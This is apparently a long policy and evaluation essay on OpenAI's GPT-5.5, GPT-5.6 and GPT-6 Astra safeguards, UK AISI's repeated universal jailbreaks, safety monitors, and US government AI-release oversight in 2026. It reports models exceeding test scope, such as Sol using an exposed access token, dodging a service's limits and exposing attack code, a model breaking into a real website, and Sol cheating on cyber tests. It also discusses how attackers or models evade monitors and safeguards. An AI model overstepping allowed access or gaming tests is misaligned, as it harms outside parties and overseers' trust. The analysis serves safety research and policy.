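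Another reader suggested testing more directly whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The reader said that success on such a test had risen from 0.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The reply was that current models lack the motivation to pursue harmful side tasks, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to ability, and that tests that use simple instructions avoid this problem. But following an instruction also takes some willingness, so those tests don't fully avoid it.

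*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) later found that low control in several openly downloadable models came partly from how their reasoning habitually starts, so scores like these may understate what a model can do. OpenAI has acknowledged that it doesn't know why control is low. GPT-5.5's score is therefore somewhat reassuring, but the fall from GPT-5.4's 0.3% to 0.2% only weakly supports the increased confidence OpenAI drew from it.

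### The missing Pro model

In several tests, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.4 Pro. Mowshowitz pointed out that readers therefore can't tell how much of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead comes from a better model and how much from the extra computation that every Pro version gets.

On the biochemistry test, OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Pro with the ordinary GPT-5.4 and lists a gain of 8.29 points. The ordinary GPT-5.5 gained only 1.35 points over GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.94 points above that. If GPT-5.4 Pro had a similar advantage over GPT-5.4, the new Pro model was barely better than the old one.

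GPT-5.4 Pro had no published safety results to compare with. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a March 2026 post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, criticised OpenAI for releasing the model without them. After a reader suggested that Pro versions run on the same underlying model, Mahajan and the co-author found OpenAI's reasoning in the GPT-5 system card, where OpenAI called results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" because only the amount of parallel computation differs. OpenAI repeated this reasoning for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz had already made a similar complaint about o3-pro, an earlier model that OpenAI left off its charts.

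The ordinary model is a better proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro on some tasks than on others. Pro scored seven points higher on biochemistry and almost three points higher on DNA design, but did no better at predicting which proteins bind. OpenAI made a sensible exception for GPT-5, testing its Pro version on biology because the model was close to the High threshold. It also tested GPT-5.5 Pro on several tasks.

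The missing results matter more for measuring progress than for judging whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release, because OpenAI's risk ratings depend mainly on what the new model can do rather than how much it improved on the last one. In areas such as biochemistry, where a large improvement triggers further investigation, comparing a Pro model with a weaker predecessor exaggerates the improvement and so makes investigation more likely.

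### How hard the next jailbreak would be to find

Mowshowitz expected that after OpenAI fixed what UK AISI had found, testers of similar skill would need only "modestly more than six hours" to break the safeguards again. He assumed that OpenAI had fixed the easiest weakness and that many others remained.

A simple model shows what this prediction depends on. Suppose the safeguards have N weaknesses and testers are equally likely to find each one in any given hour. Removing one multiplies the average time to the next success by

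N / (N − 1).

If a repair removes one weakness, the time needed to find another rises from six hours to six hours and 40 minutes if there were ten, and to 12 hours if there were two. If a repair removes half of all the weaknesses, the time doubles however many there were.

OpenAI would reply that it did more than fix one vulnerability. It made several updates, and hired red-teamers confirmed that later versions held up better against attack strategies they had seen before. This makes a larger gain plausible. But red-teamers had found six complete universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.5 had only one. Mowshowitz's estimate was a reasonable guess, but nothing OpenAI published could confirm or refute it.

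Mowshowitz was less alarmed by the jailbreak than Hashim was. He assumes that a determined enough attacker will break any model's safeguards unless the company can cut off the attacker's access as soon as it catches them. He still thinks safeguards are worth having, because making misuse annoying enough stops most people most of the time.

### Mistakes in the review

Several of the review's figures and labels are wrong or misleading:

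- *The monitor's recall.* Mowshowitz took 97.6% to mean that the monitor caught 20 of 21 serious transcripts, but that would be 95.2%. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, and it missed about five times in 210. On his reading, one transcript always escapes. On the correct one, even if all five misses were on the same transcript, the monitor would catch it about half the time, so repeated checks would help.
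- *Mythos Preview's risk level.* He wrote that "Mythos is Critical in Cybersecurity". Critical is a level in OpenAI's framework, and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model. He may be right that it would qualify, but he didn't test it against OpenAI's definition. The label also makes the two models look a whole level apart, when most of the tests available in April couldn't separate them.
- *OpenAI-Proof Q&A.* He described a fall from 5.8% to 1.7%. OpenAI gives 5.8% as the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of the three models it compared, so this isn't a fall from GPT-5.4.
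- *Tacit knowledge.* He reported a rise from 72% to 82%. The second figure appears to be GPT-5.5 Pro's 81.67%, in which case he made the kind of uneven comparison he had criticised.
- *Lost work.* He wrote that users can now recover from accidental deletions half the time. OpenAI's figure of 52% is how often GPT-5.5 perfectly undid its own changes in difficult clean-up tasks, which is different from restoring a user's lost files.

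The mistakes make some of his comparisons unreliable, but they don't affect his main complaint, which is that OpenAI didn't run some tests and didn't describe others well enough.

### Should every laboratory run every test?

Mowshowitz proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google and others cooperate so that each company runs every test any of them uses. Each company might then find dangers it hadn't thought of, and the public could compare models directly.

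Chen and colleagues have shown that this can work. They publicly released their test of control over reasoning and ran it on 13 models, including Claude models, and OpenAI now reports results from it in its system cards. Outside testers provide another kind of common measure. UK AISI, for example, tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the same simulated network.

Scores on the same test may not be comparable, because they also depend on settings and grading. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's results on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, put GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.7, while a version called GDPval-AA put Opus ahead by 1753 to 1674.

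A reader of the newsletter generally agreed with the proposal but objected that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into the training data for companies' next models. If each organisation had an independent 5% chance of leaking a test in a given year, the chance of a leak would be 5% with one organisation and about 19% with four (1 − 0.95^4). Mowshowitz had raised a related worry in the review, writing that old tests end up on the internet and that Apollo-style tests for deception were falling behind.

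The harm from a leak depends on the kind of test. A model that has seen the answers to a biology test will score too high, and the company may overestimate the danger. But if the model has learned to recognise a test for deception, it may behave well only during the test, and the company may underestimate the danger. Companies should therefore be more careful about sharing tests of behaviour than tests of knowledge.

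OpenAI also couldn't share some of its tests without giving its competitors valuable information. Monorepo-Bench and the research-debugging test use the company's own code and experiments. Others, such as the unpublished questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, are useful because few people have seen them. OpenAI could share the method for building such a test so that each company could write its own version, but the scores would no longer be directly comparable.

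If tests need to stay secret and still allow comparison, it would make more sense for one trusted outside organisation to hold the questions and test every company's models. Fewer people would see the questions, and every model would be tested with the same settings. The tester would still need the companies' cooperation to test models before release, and it would need a large budget. Mahajan's co-author lost $6,000 worth of computing when the pair accidentally ran a single biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper version. The pair proposed something more modest: a team of one to three people at an existing organisation that would quickly test each leading model after its release.

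## How US government testing changed from May to November 2026

In spring 2026, CAISI was the closest thing the United States had to a single outside tester for every company's models. Over the next six months, the US government became much more involved in decisions about AI releases, though often without CAISI playing the main role. The government gained early access to more companies' models, forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back the successor to GPT-5.5.

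The GPT-5.5 launch had pointed to three separate needs. Testers need access to a model before its release. Someone has to attack the safeguards in the form customers will get, which UK AISI couldn't do after OpenAI repaired them. And if a company shouldn't make the final decision, someone else needs the authority to stop a release.

| Step in 2026 | Access before release | Test of the final safeguards | Authority to stop a release |
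|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May: CAISI's agreements with three more developers | Yes | Possible, but not promised | None |
| 2 June: executive order on testing | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Not mentioned | None added |
| 12 June: export controls on two Anthropic models | No, Anthropic had already released them | Anthropic reportedly added safeguards | Yes, after release |
| 26 June: limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Yes | No stated requirement | In practice, by request |
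| 31 July: framework under the order | Yes, for developers that join | Unknown | Unknown |

### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the new agreements, CAISI can evaluate the three companies' models before and after release and carry out related research. According to NIST, staff from across the government may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through a group of national-security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so evaluators can use secret information about threats that a company's staff may not have.

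Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests, so the tests measure its abilities rather than its resistance to jailbreaks. NIST's announcement contains no commitment to test the finished safeguards separately and no mention of a power to delay or block a release. Under terms like these, GPT-5.5 could have launched on schedule even if CAISI had found the jailbreak that UK AISI found.

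The same day, Reuters reported a LinkedIn post in which the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the company had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national-security testing. The report, Rozen's *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* (2026), confirmed what the system card had disclosed twelve days earlier but added nothing about who had tested the safeguards.

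### CAISI's directors and its right to publish

CAISI took on the new agreements soon after the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, its choice for director of the center, with Chris Fall. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign as director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department that Burns lost the post after four days, and cited reports that the White House was responsible.

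Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July and said that, according to a Commerce official, the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still lacked one when Khanna wrote on 13 August.

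CAISI may also have lost some of its freedom to publish. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Budd supported a larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible because other researchers and developers build on its results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

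If there was such an instruction, it had at least one exception. In July CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna quoted that finding while complaining that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

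A ban on publishing test results for American models would make the GPT-5.5 arrangement permanent. The government would know what its testers found, but customers would depend on the company's summary.

### The June executive order

By early May the administration was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to models with strong hacking abilities. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require such vetting, but could build a voluntary version from the existing tools of CAISI and CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks.

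President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system on 2 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, says Anthropic's Mythos Preview prompted the order. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had called off the signing of a similar order over concerns that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that the signed version cut the government's time with a model from the draft's 90 days to 30.

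The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

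- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to partners, though news reports often count them back from the public release. If partners had the model for two weeks before the public, the government's access could begin 44 days before the public launch.

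The timing also makes it harder to test the final safeguards. OpenAI was still changing GPT-5.5's protections shortly before launch, and developers may give trusted partners a less restricted version than the public gets. Testers who examine a model before those partners receive it may never see the public version's safeguards. The order covers only tests of cyber capability, not of safeguards, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its biology skills wouldn't qualify.

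The order doesn't name CAISI. CAISI's parent, NIST, has a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary, while the NSA, CISA and the Treasury lead the work. The NSA has far more experience of real cyber operations than CAISI, which should help it design realistic tests, but it is much less likely to publish its findings.

The order states that its section on advanced models doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A separate clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore left the government's power to stop a release unchanged.

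Two articles in the legal journal Just Security criticised the order for nearly opposite reasons. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the usual rulemaking process. According to the other article, the order's main flaw was that it didn't make testing mandatory, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. These criticisms can both be right, since officials may have too much latitude with companies that cooperate and too little power over those that don't. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a power it already had.

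### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig described in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

An order about foreigners could have this effect because US export rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic would have had to block users abroad and also find out the nationality of each user in the United States, which online services don't usually check.

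The government eased the restriction two weeks later by letting some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the letter and put the standoff at 18 days. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

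The government cited national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the decision, and called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on formal tests or an agreed threshold. It also argued that Congress hadn't designed export controls for this purpose, and that shutting down a model already in use disrupts customers everywhere. Because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether safety was the real motive.

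If the report about Amazon is correct, two jailbreaks had very different consequences within two months. After UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI still released the model with an unverified fix, whereas a jailbreak of Anthropic's models led the US government to cut off every customer's access to them. The difference may have been justified, since the Anthropic models were newer and their jailbreak may have been worse. But without a published standard, neither company could have predicted how the government would respond.

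It is also unclear why the government lifted the export controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had led to the decision. Government testers may have tried and failed to break the new safeguards, which would be the kind of retest that GPT-5.5 didn't get. Or officials may have accepted only a description of the changes, relying on Anthropic's word as the public had relied on OpenAI's in April.

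Export controls gave the government a fast, legally binding way to stop the use of a model. But the order's terms depended on whether users were foreign, and an American criminal with a working jailbreak is just as dangerous to an American hospital as a foreign one. The controls also came after the models were already available, so anyone who wanted to misuse them had been able to do so until 12 June.

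### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government next intervened before a launch, when the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

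OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and told it which partners were taking part. An Associated Press story in The Journal went further, saying the administration had approved the partners. The difference matters because a government that only receives a list has no say over who gets the model.

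OpenAI called the preview a temporary step and said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". On 8 July, according to Axios, the administration approved a wider release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A delay of that length in April would have left ample time for experts to check GPT-5.5's repair with about 18 hours of attacks. But OpenAI's announcement didn't present the preview as time for an outside team to finish testing the safeguards. A delay reduces risk only if someone uses it to look for problems or partners use it to fix their own systems.

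The government did not publicly give a formal legal basis for the request, which came five weeks before the framework was ready. But OpenAI had good reason to agree. It had just seen the government take a competitor's models away from paying customers, and a short delay before launch must have seemed minor in comparison. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that security concerns had kept a leading company's best model from general release.

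### The framework and the lawsuit over its contents

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and discussed it with companies in staff-level meetings on 4 August. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day. The order did not require it to publish them.

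Axios also couldn't establish whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026), a policy expert at the Center for American Progress, asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer could affect safeguard testing more than anything else in the document, because American rules might keep UK AISI from testing unreleased models. UK AISI is the only government body known to have attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and it found the problem with them.

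The framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers were never likely to join a voluntary American scheme, but leaving out open models limits what the framework can achieve, because an attacker who can't get past the safeguards on a covered model can try an open one with weak safeguards or none.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group was concerned officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly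 revealed* that they revealed very little.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The government still refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. In a letter of 30 October, it said that all 30 of the records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt. An index that came with the letter describes the records without revealing their contents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it lists:

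- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 records from 25 June to 17 September, nearly all of them emails, which told AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

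The government argued that releasing the records could gravely damage national security, expose confidential business information or reveal internal advice. Parts of that case are reasonable, because the list of partners came from companies' customer lists, and a developer that knew the questions in a secret hacking test could train its model on them. But the government could presumably publish a deadline, a right of appeal or a general description of the models covered without revealing any of this. Tech Policy Press proposed keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the review applied to them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claimed exemptions by early November.

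The index describes the partners as "cleared", which supports the Associated Press's account over OpenAI's milder one. The earliest of the 28 notices to AI companies is from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. It may concern that model or Mythos 5, which some American organisations regained access to at about the same time. Either way, the government was approving named organisations weeks before it had finished the rules for doing so. The latest notice is from more than two months after GPT-5.6's wide release, so the practice probably continued with other models.

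### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner's Lawfare article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In the August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues at greater length that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did. The Commerce Department showed what it could do to Anthropic, and OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 on request and released it after the government agreed. Officials don't need to repeat the threat once companies have seen one model withdrawn.

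Several other writers reached the same view earlier. When Trump signed the order, Hyperdimensional argued that the order's voluntary programme was really a compulsory approval system, and said in late June that events had proved this right. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 request showed that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

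The administration gives a different account. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a measure to promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The administration's defenders could add that the action against Anthropic used export law rather than the order, and that OpenAI agreed to a request.

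Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to sell its product, officials can refuse, and selling without permission brings a penalty. GPT-5.6's release came close to this in practice. OpenAI wanted an open launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched widely the day after officials reportedly approved. The penalty for launching without approval was uncertain, but OpenAI had a recent example of what it might be.

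The description is less accurate legally, because no known rule required OpenAI to wait. If OpenAI had gone ahead, the government would have had to use a separate power, such as export controls, and might have had to defend that use in court. The order's text doesn't settle the dispute. It says only that one section doesn't authorise licensing, and it doesn't forbid officials from getting a similar result by other means.

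The evidence is weaker for the months after July. The emails in the index show that the government approved early partners, not that it approved public releases. The clearest test of whether the framework is voluntary would be what happened to a developer that declined to join and launched a covered model anyway.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is unproven as a description of the framework. Informal licensing may be worse for companies than a formal system, because a licensing law would normally set criteria and allow an appeal. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model, or hold back one company's product while clearing a competitor's. It didn't allege that either had happened, but said that secrecy makes such abuses hard to rule out.

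The think tank accepted that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It recommended that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Such a law would give the authority to stop a release a firmer legal basis, but it would still need to specify what a tester must find before officials can use that authority.

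### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill to limit that power, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

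After June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in making officials go to court first. The requirement would also protect other developers from a decision made out of political hostility, since a judge would have to see the evidence. But it would protect them only if the government couldn't use export controls to get around it.

The draft's standard would almost certainly not have stopped GPT-5.5. A jailbreak and an unverified fix don't prove that a catastrophe is imminent, especially when the model had succeeded in only one of ten attempts on an undefended test network.

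Under Anthropic's draft bill, an incomplete test would also help the company, because the government would have to prove that the model was dangerous. UK AISI's unfinished retest would therefore have helped OpenAI. It would have counted against the company under a licensing system, which would have required OpenAI to show that its repaired safeguards worked. A company could even benefit from giving testers a version that didn't work. Congress could avoid this by requiring a completed test of the final safeguards before any launch, and using the court procedure only when the government wants to block a model outright.

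The draft wouldn't have required evaluators to hold a licence. This would have made it easier for new testing organisations to start work, but it would have removed one way of discouraging lenient ones. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

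## How later OpenAI models and safeguards fared, July to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July 2026, after the limited preview that the White House had asked for. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI rated all three High for cyber and biological risk, the same as GPT-5.5, and described their safeguards in much more detail than it had in April. This time UK AISI attacked the cyber safeguards in rounds, with OpenAI repairing them in between, and found a universal jailbreak in every round.

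### What OpenAI added for GPT-5.6

The main addition was a set of activation classifiers. A language model represents text internally as large sets of numbers, called activations, and a classifier can learn which patterns in those numbers tend to come before harmful content. When a classifier detects such a pattern in Sol or Terra, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the content is harmful, the system blocks it; otherwise, the reply continues.

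This could help against jailbreaks that disguise a request. An attacker may be able to hide the subject from a monitor that reads only the text, but the model still has to interpret the request, and its activations may reflect what it means. The separate check is a possible weak point, because an attack that fools the check will get through even if the classifier flags it. OpenAI also has to train the classifiers separately for each model, and Luna doesn't have them.

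OpenAI also automated much of its search for universal jailbreaks. It said the effort took more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip. To test whether a jailbreak would help an attacker, OpenAI tried it on CyberGym, the benchmark of old software vulnerabilities, in tasks with hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. With the safeguards on, Sol at first solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI made further changes.

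This kind of test is more informative than counting forbidden replies because it measures how much an attacker could get done. But here too, the fall to zero was for an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

Outside testers also got much deeper access. Four private red-teaming organisations started testing on 3 June, more than a month before the wide release. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI had the same information and the exact wording of the policy. Real attackers have to guess why an attempt failed, so they would probably need longer than these testers to find the same weakness.

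### What the new figures show

On difficult prompts from real use, compliance with OpenAI's cyber policy rose from 0.928 for GPT-5.5 to 0.981 for Sol, which more than reversed the decline after GPT-5.4. The share of safe replies to the most severe biological requests fell slightly, from 0.958 to 0.943, although Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless ones.

OpenAI also said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This is probably because OpenAI was now blocking many requests it used to allow, rather than because the safeguards stopped ten times as many attacks. If the old safeguards had caught 80% of truly forbidden requests, catching all of them would have increased the number of blocks by only a quarter. Better detection alone could explain a tenfold increase only if the old safeguards had missed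 nearly all such requests. That is less likely, because OpenAI said Sol's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's and warned that the new measures would inconvenience legitimate users. It let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI also published the monitor's recall, which it hadn't done for GPT-5.5. On a deliberately hard test set, the whole monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber cases and 94.8% of the biological ones. The set includes borderline examples, so the system may do better on obvious misuse, though it may do worse on new jailbreaks.

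The monitor's two cyber checks also seem to miss many of the same cases. The system caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's output. If the misses were independent, only about 5% of cases would escape both checks (0.251 × 0.202). In fact, 19.4% did, almost as many as the 20.2% that the output check missed. If OpenAI ran both checks on the same examples, checking the prompt added very little protection. OpenAI gave no precision figures, so outsiders can't tell how much legitimate security work the stricter settings block.

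### UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks

OpenAI reported that UK AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to preserve its hacking ability on public benchmarks.

By the time it launched GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. OpenAI doesn't say whether the institute attacked the final version, but it knew at launch that the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it hadn't known whether UK AISI could break the repaired safeguards.

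These results broadly fit Mowshowitz's prediction that, after the April repair, skilled testers would need only modestly more than six hours to break the safeguards again. The comparison isn't exact, because he was writing about GPT-5.5 and these tests involved a different model with extra layers of protection. UK AISI's inside information may also have helped it find a successful attack sooner.

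The repeated successes are better evidence for his reasoning than the time taken. If the safeguards had only a few weaknesses, fixing some after each round should soon have made the remaining ones hard to find. Either many weaknesses remained, or OpenAI's changes blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying flaws.

### Can safeguards stop an attack that needs many steps?

OpenAI responded that a jailbreak alone doesn't cause severe harm, because an attacker has to complete a chain of steps and the safeguards can block each one. It designed its cyber safeguards around three possible disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar attack on international banking. It estimated that getting serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

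Safeguards that rarely block a single step can still stop most attacks that need many steps. If each step gets past the safeguards with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the attacker succeeds about 0.5% of the time. A similar effect may explain why OpenAI's best automated jailbreak solved only 10% of the CyberGym tasks before the final repairs, even though it hardly reduced the model's ability.

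But an attacker who can retry does much better. With three attempts at each step, the chance of completing all 50 becomes

(1 − 0.1^3)^50 ≈ 95%.

The argument therefore depends heavily on account enforcement to stop the attacker from retrying. It also depends on the steps being independent, but a universal jailbreak that works at one step will often work at the next. OpenAI worried less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, since an attacker would need a new one at each turn. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks that worked through long tasks.

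The models' limited capabilities were a stronger defence. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help, so even an attacker with a perfect jailbreak would have needed considerable skill. That protection lasts only until a more capable model is available, and OpenAI released one eight weeks later.

### The private biology bounty

On the day GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI announced a private biology bounty with the reward doubled to $50,000. The bounty covered GPT-5.6 and, until testing ended on 27 July, GPT-5.5. OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

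The announcement named no winner, and OpenAI reported no winning result when it described the safeguards of GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A participant may still have won, but the non-disclosure agreement would have kept them from saying so. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone won, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded or because it wanted more capable people to try.

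### Cyber tests that reached real systems

Capability tests can themselves cause harm, because they instruct models with weakened safeguards to attack something. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two sets of outside tests in which models went beyond the simulated systems they were supposed to attack.

UK AISI's tests had started on 25 July. The models had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden text. UK AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers and given the models live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which a model exceeded the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each model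 made, so the split doesn't show which developer's models were more likely to exceed the scope.

In one event, Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed online, tried to get around an outside service's limits and registered accounts with other services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

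The second set of tests, run by Irregular, did affect an outsider. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. It also found and used login details for the site. Irregular paused the tests. It hadn't found any effect beyond the site's own data.

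OpenAI had already reported in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in UK AISI's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

These incidents complicate calls for more testing. Isolating a model from the internet protects other people but removes tools that real attackers would use. Testers can reduce the danger with clearer instructions and closer monitoring. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it permits internet access and what should make a tester stop. Tests of safeguards carry less of this risk because the protections stay on unless a jailbreak gets past them.

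### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the first model it had rated Critical for cyber risk. The most important tests were similar to VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 had failed to produce a complete exploit. This time OpenAI's experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they couldn't give it ideas or steer its research.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then discovered that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

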